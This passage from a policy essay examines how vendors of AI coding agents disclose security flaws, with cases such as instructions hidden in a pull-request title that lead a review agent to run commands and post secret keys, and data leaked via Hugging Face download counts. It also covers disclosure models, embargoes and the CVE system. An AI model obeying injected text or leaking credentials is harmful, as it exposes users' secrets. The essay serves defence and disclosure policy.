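Some smaller tools did better by this measure. Cline, Crush, Kilo Code and OpenCode had a reserved CVE for every flaw the two researchers reported.

A flaw without a CVE may still have been fixed. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman stopped counting after 81 reports, which had produced 18 CVEs and, according to their slides, "many more fixes and acknowledgements". They found that most of the large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor paid them about $50,000 in bounties. Some vendors disagreed that running commands through prompt injection was a severe problem. Of the 26 command-injection reports, 19 had no CVE, but the slides do not break these down into fixed,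 disputed and ignored, so it would be wrong to conclude that vendors concealed all 19 flaws. Some of the CVEs may have been assigned later.

The tally is also weak evidence about agents in general, because Ashkenazi and Tsukerman chose which products to attack and which kinds of bug to look for. Claude Code may have 14 reports to Antigravity's five because they spent more hours on Claude Code. They warn that an agent with few CVEs probably doesn't have few vulnerabilities. Such counts also omit the flaws that vendors find and fix themselves without telling anyone, which makes vendors look more open than they are. But researchers whose reports promptly led to advisories have less reason to complain to journalists, so press coverage makes vendors look more secretive than they are. Nobody outside the companies can tell which distortion is larger.

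### Comment and Control

The best-documented case of vendors staying silent involves agents that run automatically on GitHub. *Comment and Control* (2026), by the security researcher Aonan Guan, describes how outsiders could hijack Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. To hijack Anthropic's tool, the attacker put instructions in the title of a proposed change to a project. The agent read the title while reviewing the change, ran the attacker's commands and posted the project's secret access keys in a comment. By default, GitHub withholds such keys from jobs that outsiders trigger this way, but some projects override the default.

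Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Anthropic asked whether the same technique could steal access keys, and Guan showed that it could. In November Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid Guan $100 and updated its documentation. Google paid $1,337. Microsoft-owned GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then reverse-engineered the agent's code and showed that GitHub had built defences against this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. When Guan published the details on 15 April, none of the three companies had issued a CVE or an advisory.

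Customers on pinned versions were most at risk from the lack of a public warning. Projects that use an agent on GitHub specify which version they want, and cautious maintainers pin an exact one so that a tampered update can't reach them unnoticed. Pinning also keeps out fixes until someone changes the version number, and The Next Web pointed out that there was no CVE or advisory to give them a reason to do so. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly pinned to a vulnerable version.

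Updating would not have made customers safe either. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective wording to the agent's instructions but left it with the same tools. Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used to read the keys. Guan did not attempt a full bypass afterwards but believes a modified attack would still work, since other commands can read the same information. Customers therefore needed advice on which tools and keys to take away from the agent even more than they needed a new version. An advisory can give that advice when no complete fix exists.

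Neither Guan nor Lyons reports that anyone stole keys from a real project in this way. Customers went without a warning for about five months after Anthropic had confirmed a critical flaw, but the case does not show that the delay harmed anyone.

### The flaws shown at Black Hat USA

Anthropic handled a similar flaw differently in June 2026. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who had found the flaw, demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at Black Hat USA in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories with the default settings, so no vendor could blame a customer's configuration. Meged found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub tool, then two more, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one.

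The last of the three received the identifier CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user. An attacker could upload files there and instruct the agent to fetch certain ones. The site publishes download counts, so the attacker could read stolen data from them. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains this mechanism and lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. The entry is dated 23 June, about six weeks before the talk. A company with a pinned copy could look up its version number and see that it had to update.

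*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present. OpenAI separated the stages of its automated workflow and documented that the instruction file AGENTS.md could contain an attacker's text. Underhill mentions a CVE only for Anthropic.

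The type of fault probably explains much of the difference between Anthropic's two decisions. The Hugging Face flaw came from one overly broad list entry in an installed product with numbered versions, and Anthropic could correct it completely. Guan's attack worked because the agent had powerful tools and secret keys while it read text from strangers, and no single change would fix that. Vendors seem more willing to disclose a flaw once they can say it is fixed.

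This explanation doesn't cover every case. Most of the command injections in Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's tally were also ordinary programming mistakes, and most had no CVE. Amazon and Cursor assigned CVEs for GhostApproval, the pattern of misleading approval prompts that Wiz found, but Anthropic rejected it. A customer can't infer from a vendor's last advisory that the vendor will publish the next flaw.

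### Reasons for staying silent

None of the three companies in the Comment and Control case answered Lyons's questions, so the only evidence of their reasons for publishing nothing is what they told researchers and the arguments common in the industry.

One argument against publishing an advisory is that customers have nothing to do when the vendor repairs a hosted agent on its own servers. Willison (2026) described an example in July, a flaw in the hosted version of Claude. A malicious website could get the assistant to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following a series of links, one letter at a time. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the assistant's web tool from following links inside pages it had fetched, and no user had to install anything. An advisory would still have mattered to anyone whose details had already leaked, and only Anthropic could check whether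 anyone's had.

The argument is much weaker for Comment and Control. Claude Code Security Review and Gemini CLI Action run in the customer's own workflow, at the version the customer has chosen. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, but GitHub told Guan that it was still exploring ways to restrict the exposure, so it had no finished fix to rely on. Anthropic has also disclosed a Claude Code flaw after most users already had the fix. The flaw let the agent read files outside its permitted folder. According to the advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), users on automatic updates had already received the fix, so the advisory was useful mainly to the minority who had turned updates off.

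GitHub's stated reason was that Guan's finding was a "previously identified architectural limitation". Anthropic likewise paid no bounty for the flaw Willison described, saying its own staff had already found it. A vendor can fairly refuse to pay a researcher who has told it nothing new, but prior knowledge is a poor reason not to tell customers, because the vendor has had more time to warn them. In the Copilot attack, the instructions were in a part of the message that GitHub does not display, so the developer who assigned the task to the agent saw only a harmless request. Even developers who know that prompt injection exists can't be expected to know that a particular product, with particular settings, will publish their keys.

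The argument that details help attackers is stronger, and AI has made it more pressing. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's view that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the flaw secret while preparing a fix is less useful. Both an advisory and the fix can provide such clues. In Guan's case, Anthropic blocked the command by changing publicly visible code. An attacker could read the change, but customers received no notice that it mattered. An advisory can also leave out the attack and give only the affected versions, the possible harm and the remedy.

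Secrecy is easier to justify while no fix exists, provided the vendor is working on one. Google did not meet that condition with two flaws in Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google accepted both as valid security flaws but rated them hard to exploit and did not patch them. Pillar Security, which had found them, replied that an attacker only needs a developer to trust a poisoned repository. Once Pillar published its findings in July 2026, secrecy could no longer protect Antigravity's users.

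Anthropic's main defence was that its documentation warns users. The company told Guan that the review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The documentation advises customers to use the tool only on changes from people they trust, and recommends a setting that requires a project's maintainers to approve outside contributions before the tool runs. Customers who followed this advice would have been much safer, and the warning may be enough for new users. But Anthropic updated that section in November 2025, and a customer who set up the tool in September had no particular reason to read the page again. The same objection applies to OpenAI's note about AGENTS.md, since Novee's researchers warned that organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable. An advisory linking to the documentation would have given existing customers a reason to reread it.

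## Whether and when disclosure should be compulsory

The case for a legal duty to disclose rests on four premises: vendors learn of flaws before their users do, users or authorities can act on the information, vendors disclose too little voluntarily, and disclosure speeds up repair more than it helps attackers. The last premise is the most doubtful. It also determines when disclosure should be required, because publishing a flaw can be harmful on the day the vendor learns of it but beneficial two weeks later.

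### What vendors know, and who could use it

Agent vendors usually know about a flaw first. In the Comment and Control case, Anthropic had confirmed the flaw about five months before its customers could read about it, and the vendor of a hosted agent holds logs that nobody else can see. But vendors can no longer count on being the only ones who know for long. In spring 2026, Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious flaw in the Linux kernel, later called Dirty Frag. According to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), a second researcher independently reported it nine hours later. If two researchers can find the same flaw within a day, an attacker may have found it too.

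Customers who know about a vulnerability can often act on it even without a fix, by disconnecting an agent from their email, revoking an access key or requiring approval for every command. Authorities can act too. On 23 November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, as exploited. Federal agencies had three days to patch it (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*).

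Customers do not benefit equally, though. *Network Security*, an economics paper on disclosure policy, points out that publishing a flaw with an update protects only the customers who install the update, and also helps attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. A company with a security team gains from an early warning, but a freelance developer who never reads advisories may be worse off.

There is fairly good evidence that vendors disclose too little. In Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's tally, 19 of 26 command-injection reports had no CVE. Vendors hold back because publishing hurts them, while their customers bear most of the losses from an attack they were not warned about. Large customers can correct some of this by writing notice clauses into their contracts, but individual users lack the bargaining power to do so.

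### The protected period

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model how long a vendor should have before a flaw becomes public as a game between the vendor and a planner acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC. The planner sets a protected period, after which it publishes the flaw. The vendor knows the deadline and decides when to release a patch. A faster patch costs more to develop, and a slower one leaves customers exposed for longer, but the vendor considers only part of the customers' losses.

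A simplified example shows how the deadline works. Suppose attacks cost customers $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $50,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. If the vendor bears 20% of these losses, each day's delay costs it $2,000 before publication and $10,000 afterwards. Suppose also that each day cut from the patching time costs more than the last, and that around day 45 the cost of finishing a day sooner is $6,000. With a 45-day protected period, the vendor will release the patch on day 45, because finishing a day sooner would cost about $6,000 to save $2,000, and finishing a day later would save about $6,000 but cost $10,000.

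For society, day 45 is still too late, because each day earlier would save customers $10,000 and cost $6,000 in engineering. The planner should therefore shorten the protected period. Arora and colleagues reach the same general result: vendors typically patch more slowly than is best for society, and the planner does best by shortening the period. They also find that the patch sometimes arrives on the day of publication. In that case, the threat of publication speeds up the patch without giving attackers any time with a public, unpatched flaw. If the vendor cannot meet the deadline, attackers do get that time, and customers lose money at the higher rate until the patch is ready.

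In one extension of the model, a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, which weakens a common argument for delaying disclosure. In another, the planner can publish sooner if some users can protect themselves with a workaround, though users who can't may end up worse off. Agents allow many workarounds, because users can usually remove a tool or a permission by changing a setting. Indirect prompt injection has no complete patch, so a deadline for it would have to apply to workarounds like these.

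The model assumes that vendors respond to publication. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public vulnerability database. They found that disclosing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release the missing patch on any given day. If that daily probability stayed constant, an average wait of 100 days would shrink to about 40.

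The evidence that public disclosure speeds up patching is weaker than it looks. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the original researchers' data, covering 2001 to 2003, and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones. A likely explanation is that researchers reported the worst flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After accounting for severity, the blog concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in an updated version.

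The 35% figure seems to have the wrong sign. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner, and the blog's output gives positive coefficients to severe flaws and open-source products, as expected. On this reading, vendors fixed flaws of average severity faster after private reports in 2001 and 2002, but faster after public ones, by a factor of about 1.4, in 2003. The model also explains little of the variation in patch times. Publication probably does put pressure on vendors, but the data are too old and too sensitive to the method for a legislator to judge how much.

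Later evidence comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if no fix exists. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team holds back the details for another 30 days so that users can install the fix. By Project Zero's own figures, the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, when only one flaw went past the deadline and its extension. This fits the model, but there was no comparison group, so vendors may have been getting faster anyway.

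Ninety days would be a generous limit for agents. Anthropic took no more than 90 days to fix each of the three Claude Code flaws that Check Point reported. Amazon and Google also fixed GhostApproval within 90 days, and Cursor missed the limit by eight days. The limit would have mattered most to customers of Augment and Windsurf, who would have heard of the danger in May. Neither company had announced a fix when Wiz published its findings in July.

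### Rescorla's objection

The sceptical case goes back to the security researcher Eric Rescorla. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considers someone who has just discovered a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the finder reports it, the vendor publishes an advisory and a fix together, and attackers exploit the people who are slow to install it. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. If the finder stays silent, there is some probability p that an attacker will find the same flaw. That attacker's secret use of it costs C_priv, and the flaw eventually becomes public anyway, which adds C_pub. Reporting therefore reduces the expected losses only if

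p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 91%, and even if they do equal damage, 50%. Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, which would suggest that the program has very many flaws and that two people seldom find the same one.

Critics disputed both quantities in the inequality. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper, one reader objected that secret attacks need not be small, because a worm (a program that spreads by itself) could do more damage through an undisclosed flaw than through a known one. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) used data from the operating system OpenBSD to challenge the idea that the supply of vulnerabilities never runs down.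 Ozment and Stuart Schechter later confirmed a decline but found that it began later and was slower than the first analysis had predicted.

Rediscovery has almost certainly become more common since then. It was never negligible in popular software. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a 2009 Windows flaw that at least six researchers found independently. AI tools now lead many people to the same flaws. Jericho cites a test in which the company Aisle showed eight small, cheap models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic's Mythos had found, and all eight detected it. Aisle had picked out the right code beforehand, which made the task much easier, so the result is an upper limit on what such models would find unaided.

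Rescorla's argument also applies less directly to a vendor than to an outside finder. A vendor that already knows of a flaw can repair it, and if the agent is hosted, the repair protects everyone before attackers can read about the flaw. C_pub is then close to zero. The inequality doesn't justify leaving the flaw unrepaired, but it provides no reason to publish. The reasons to publish are outside the model, since customers' data may already have leaked and other vendors' products may have the same flaw.

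### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 copies of an installed agent share a flaw. If the flaw is kept secret, the few attackers who know of it compromise 0.1% of the copies a day, and the vendor takes 90 days to fix it, by which time about 900 copies have been compromised. If the flaw is published at once, more attackers exploit it and the rate rises to 0.5% a day, but the vendor and its customers hurry and fix it in 15 days. About 750 copies are then compromised, which is fewer than under secrecy.

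The margin is so thin that three more days of exposure would erase it. If automated attackers push the rate after publication to 2% a day, the loss is about 3,000 copies and secrecy is much better. These figures are invented, and they ignore the fact that nobody can compromise the same copy twice, which overstates the 3,000 by roughly 400.

| Scenario | Copies compromised per day | Days | Total |
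|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Immediate publication, attackers working by hand | 50 | 15 | 750 |
| Immediate publication, automated attackers | 200 | 15 | 3,000 |
| Secrecy, but attackers find the flaw themselves more often | 40 | 90 | 3,600 |
| Fix after 30 days, published together with the advisory; 90% of copies update at once | 10, then 20 | 30, then 15 | 600 |

AI can also raise the rate of attacks on undisclosed flaws, so the choice between publication and secrecy depends on which attack rate rises more. If automated attackers exploit published flaws at a rate of 2% a day, publication is again the better choice once the rate for undisclosed flaws exceeds about 0.33% a day. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when attackers can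 search for unknown flaws with little effort.

The last row of the table has the best result because the vulnerability stays secret only while the vendor is working on a fix, and because most copies update themselves. Even there, half of the loss falls on the 10% of copies that don't update at once, and an advisory is meant for the customers who run them.

### Attackers who read the fix

The events of 2026 suggest that the rate of attack after publication has risen sharply, and that flaws now effectively become public earlier than vendors intend. The clearest case is cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. According to OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), a researcher reported the flaw on 11 August, the maintainers posted the fix for public discussion on 14 August, and they released it on 20 August. Willison (2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy,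 one of the developers who worked on the fix, who says that probes for this type of flaw reached the website within about ten minutes of the posting. Madhavapeddy adds that a release within a week or two is reasonable by the usual standard.

For six days, attackers could read about the flaw while ordinary users had no release to install, which is worse than under any policy in the worked example. This single case is limited evidence, since a probe isn't a break-in and automated scanners try similar tricks on websites all the time. Still, the timing is suggestive, and Madhavapeddy also tested the idea directly. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's finding that the developer's own agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of what the flaw was about. When Claude Fable refused the task, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one vendor's safeguards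 don't prevent this.

Dirty Frag followed the same course. Linux developers fix flaws in public and rely on nobody noticing which changes are security fixes. According to Jericho, a security researcher posted a link to the fix without comment, and a reader with no inside knowledge worked out the flaw and published a working exploit five days before the embargo was due to end. People have done this by hand for years. But when jefftk showed the change to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch, all three answered yes. Without the description, one answered that it certainly was, one that it probably was and one that it probably wasn't. Each model had only one try, so the test shows little beyond how easy the check is to run.

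Attackers' agents also find flaws without any hint. Constantin reports Amazon's account of an attack in September 2026, in which a team of AI agents went from mapping MONAI Label to writing files on a university's server in about 11 minutes, using an unpublished flaw. The same agents spent 16 hours on another university's database without success. Secrecy still protects a good deal of software, but a vendor can't tell in advance whether agents could exploit its own product within minutes.

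Several people have concluded that embargoes must change. Jefftk favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, arguing that long ones create a false sense that there is no hurry. InfoQ summarises Madhavapeddy's proposal as faster patching and faster release. The worked example gives a rough target. If attackers compromise 2% of copies each day after publication, immediate publication beats 90 days of secrecy only if exposure ends within four and a half days.

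Agent vendors are better placed to meet such a target than most, because few of them have to develop fixes in public, as the OCaml and Linux maintainers do, and many agents update themselves. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of even a closed program to see what changed, so the vendor should treat releasing a fix as disclosure. For installed agents, the vendor should publish the advisory on the same day as the fix, so that attackers aren't the only ones who learn of the vulnerability. A law that set only a long maximum period, such as 90 days, would let vendors publish the advisory well after the fix.

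### Who should hear first

Disclosure need not mean publication, and telling a smaller group first can give some of the benefit at less risk.

| Recipient | What it can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, in confidence | Check that the vendor is acting; warn hospitals, banks and other exposed operators | Theft or misuse of a store of unpatched flaws |
| Other affected vendors | Fix the same flaw in their own products | A leak, or a public fix by one vendor before the others are ready |
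| The public | Every customer can update, restrict the agent or stop using it | Attackers learn at the same time |

The case for telling other vendors is strong, as a flaw in the web protocol HTTP/2 showed. The security firm Calif reports in *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* that it told the makers of nginx, a web server, in April 2026, and that they shipped a fix the next day. The makers of Apache, another web server, heard on 27 May and fixed the flaw the same day. Calif used the two public fixes to discover that products from Microsoft and others had the same weakness, and attackers could have done so too. Agents can have the same problem, since GhostApproval affected six products and many prompt attacks work on more than one model.

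Secrets get harder to keep as more companies share them. Jericho thinks two vendors have a fair chance of keeping one and twenty a very poor chance. A mistake can also end an embargo. In 2023 Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on a set of flaws called LogoFAIL eight days early. In October 2026, after a two-month effort to repair flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, OpenAI proposed disclosing flaws in stages. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the order. The software's maintainers first build and test a fix, then selected organisations get time to prepare. Governments learn of the flaw next, followed by a wider group of operators, and everyone gets guidance after the release. The maintainers decide who gets early access based on an organisation's protective role, the time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. They would revisit the timetable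 if the flaw leaked, if attackers used it or if a public patch revealed it.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is ready and bar anyone from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports made to the industry ministry reach other state bodies, including one that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more unknown flaws. The evidence for this is a correlation, and outsiders can't check which reports,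 if any, were used in attacks.

The EU faced a similar objection while negotiating the CRA. In an open letter of October 2023, more than 50 security experts warned that early reporting would give dozens of government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws. They argued that intelligence services might use the list and that criminals or foreign states might steal it. They asked lawmakers to forbid its use for intelligence and to require reports only after a fix was available.

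The final Act partly addresses these concerns. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) explains that vendors must report only actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, so the authorities do not receive every flaw a company finds. Someone who stole these reports would therefore mostly get flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, though other attackers would still find them useful. Vendors send each report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it on to its counterparts in other countries, but it can delay doing so under exceptional circumstances, for example when sharing would create a serious and immediate risk. Ruohonen and Timmers consider the conditions for delay so loose that most cases could in principle qualify.

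Limits on sharing reduce the risk of leaks, but they do not stop the first government to receive the report from misusing it. Limiting the detail in the report is a better protection. A regulator can supervise a vendor if it knows the product, the affected versions, the likely harm and the planned fix date, and it rarely needs a working attack. But this protection is limited, because Madhavapeddy's experiment shows that a capable agent can turn even a vague description into an exploit.

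A confidential report to a regulator also puts less pressure on the vendor than publication does. In the model of Arora, Telang and Xu, vendors hurry because publication makes delay more expensive. A confidential report doesn't raise that cost unless the regulator can set a deadline and then fine the vendor or publish the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, reprints the abstract of an article in which Melissa Hathaway calls for disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort. That would need authorities that can press vendors for repairs as well as receive reports.

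### The reward for not looking

A duty to disclose that begins when the vendor knows of a flaw can discourage the vendor from looking for flaws. Suppose a round of testing costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, and that finding it early saves the vendor $300,000. The expected saving is $30,000, so the vendor tests. Now suppose the law makes each known flaw cost the vendor another $150,000 in reports, advisories and lost sales. The expected saving falls to $15,000, which is less than the cost of testing. A vendor that considers only its own costs then stops testing, which leaves its customers worse off than they were without the law.

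The result changes if outsiders also look for flaws. If there is an even chance that a researcher will later report the same flaw, the vendor expects to bear half of the $150,000 even without testing. Testing is then worth $22,500, so the vendor resumes it. Independent research weakens the incentive to avoid finding flaws without any extra penalty, and cheap AI tools are making such research more common. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in a discussion quoted by Willison that the project had about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of the reports contained something worth looking at.

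Vendors can still avoid knowing about vulnerabilities by being hard to reach or by ignoring reports. Piao and colleagues found no way to report a vulnerability to 36% of AI vendors. Wiz reported the PHP flaws on 24 August 2026, and according to the timeline that Willison reproduces, the PHP team acknowledged them on 21 September. PHP is a volunteer-supported project and its team was probably busy, but if a company's legal deadline ran from acknowledgement, the company could gain four weeks by replying as late. The deadline should run from the report's arrival, and the law should treat a vendor as knowing what ordinary testing would have revealed.

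The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires vendors to test their products regularly and to have a policy for receiving reports, and market authorities can carry out sweeps to check compliance. But vendors must report a vulnerability only when there is "reliable evidence" of exploitation, and Ruohonen and Timmers ask whose evidence counts. If the vendor alone decides, it has a reason not to search its logs. They also note that the duty does not cover silent patching, where a vendor finds a flaw and fixes it without telling anyone.

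Outside researchers can check vendors only if it is safe for them to do so. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues list the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators among the main obstacles to reporting AI flaws. They recommend that developers offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or otherwise punish people who test a system in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but that policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Researchers often need an account to test an agent, so losing it can end their work.

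Voluntary disclosure is not enough, because the vendors with the most to hide are the least likely to promise it. If the law compels vendors to disclose the flaws they know about, it should also protect people who report flaws to them. That protection should be limited to researchers who attack only their own accounts or test data, stop once the flaw is clear, and give the vendor a fair chance to fix it. Vendors could also face lower penalties for flaws they find and report promptly, but they should remain liable for the harm those flaws cause. Otherwise, a vendor could avoid paying for a leak by being the first to report it.

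## How well the CVE system handles agent flaws

If the law required vendors to publish flaws, the obvious place to publish them would be the CVE list, which security teams and their scanners already use. But the list suits installed software with version numbers better than it suits agents, and vendors have considerable control over what appears on it.

### Who assigns an identifier

The organisations that assign CVEs, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), include software makers, researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. The CNA closest to the product, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to decide whether to assign one. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should, but does not have to, publish a flaw and assign it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if other people need to act or assess their risk. The heaviest penalty for ignoring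 the rules is loss of CNA status.

An outsider can still get a CVE identifier for a flaw if the vendor refuses to assign one, but this is easier once the flaw is public. The vendor then has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't respond, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign the identifier within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure. The August 2026 revision of the rules helps researchers somewhat, because a CNA now loses its right to decide first if it accepts requests only on terms that hinder assignment or publication, as a bounty programme's confidentiality clause might.

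AI companies now find many flaws in other people's software, and the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets some of them assign CVE identifiers for a six-month trial. They may not assign identifiers for the products of a supplier that is itself a CNA. If one company's model finds a flaw in a rival's agent, the rival might therefore still be the one to decide whether the flaw gets an identifier.

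### From record to scanner

A CVE record must include at least one affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a description in English and a link to a public source. It does not have to include a severity score or the version that contains the fix.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Its analysts then add details, a process called enrichment. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), analysts spend about 80% of their time scoring severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and writing the product's name and affected versions in a standard machine-readable form. A scanner compares these names with the software on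 a company's machines and raises an alert when they match. If the name is missing, a scanner that depends on the NVD may not raise an alert for a flaw that has a valid CVE.

Severity scores depend heavily on who assigns them. When the inspector general's specialists scored flaws independently, their results were identical for only 8 of 69 flaws (12%). *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, wrongly presents this as the rate at which NIST's scores match those of independent assessors. The test was strict, because two specialists had to agree on all eight choices behind a score, and they may often have come close. Even so, if a law set repair deadlines by CVSS score, vendors would have many grounds to dispute their deadlines.

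Product names take even longer to produce than scores, especially when a product is not yet in NIST's dictionary. This particularly affects agents, since many are new. CISA stopped producing the names in December 2024, partly because of the time they took, and NIST is now the only government source.

### Volume, backlog and funding

The CVE Program published 48,171 records in 2025, or about 132 a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 174 a day by spring 2026, and that Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected about 70,000 records for the year.

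NIST had already fallen behind after its contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024. Its backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up (NIST, 2026). In April 2026 it stopped trying to enrich every record. AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed* lists three groups that now get priority: flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", which includes products with elevated privileges or access to sensitive data. NIST still lists other flaws but does not schedule them for analysis. It also moved unexploited flaws in the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

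Many agents have the kind of access that the critical-software definition describes, so their flaws may qualify for priority enrichment. Otherwise, customers may have to email NIST to request it. Nearly 80% of CNAs already supply severity scores, so the missing product name is likely to be the more serious gap for an obscure agent.

The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE, the non-profit that runs it for the US government, warned that its contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. The scare encouraged alternatives, including a decentralised numbering scheme from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. *Policy Pulse* reports that the programme's funding became a protected budget line in January 2026. The immediate danger has passed, but another country that wrote CVEs into its law would depend on a US budget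 decision.

### The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list

CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. Federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, which was traditionally about two weeks and is now as little as three days for the most critical flaws.

The best evidence that listing changes behaviour comes from repair times. In 2024 the security-ratings company Bitsight, which scans organisations' systems from the internet, reported that the median repair time was 174 days for flaws on CISA's list and 621 days for others. Listing probably explains only part of the difference. CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, and news of attacks makes customers hurry anyway. CISA also lists only flaws with a clear remedy, and some of the unlisted flaws may have had none. The gap was much smaller in CISA's own 2023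 comparison, in which federal agencies repaired listed flaws nine days faster on average, and 36 days faster on systems that face the internet.

Bitsight also found that federal agencies were considerably more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. The list is public but binds only the agencies, so the deadline itself probably matters, although agencies may simply have better security teams. A stronger study would follow the same flaws before and after listing, or compare flaws under similar attack that CISA listed at different times.

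None of these comparisons shows that a CVE alone speeds up repair, because the slower flaws had CVEs too. They give more support to a binding deadline for the organisations that run the software than to publication alone.

A flaw nevertheless needs a CVE to enter the KEV list. In Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's tally, only seven of 26 command-injection reports on coding agents had one. If attackers had used any of the other 19 flaws, CISA could not have listed it until somebody assigned an identifier. CISA does list AI tools when they qualify. An April issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, that let anyone run code on the server without logging in. Attackers were using it within 20 hours of the advisory, so even a three-day deadline would have come too late for the first victims.

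### An agent flaw in a CVE record

Some prompt-injection flaws fit the format easily. GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces the record for a flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting platform, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. The table compares that record with one for a similar flaw in an imaginary hosted email agent.

| Part of the record | GitLab (CVE-2024-3303) | Hosted email agent |
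|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Three ranges of version numbers | Dates at best; the model, its mode and the connected tools may all matter |
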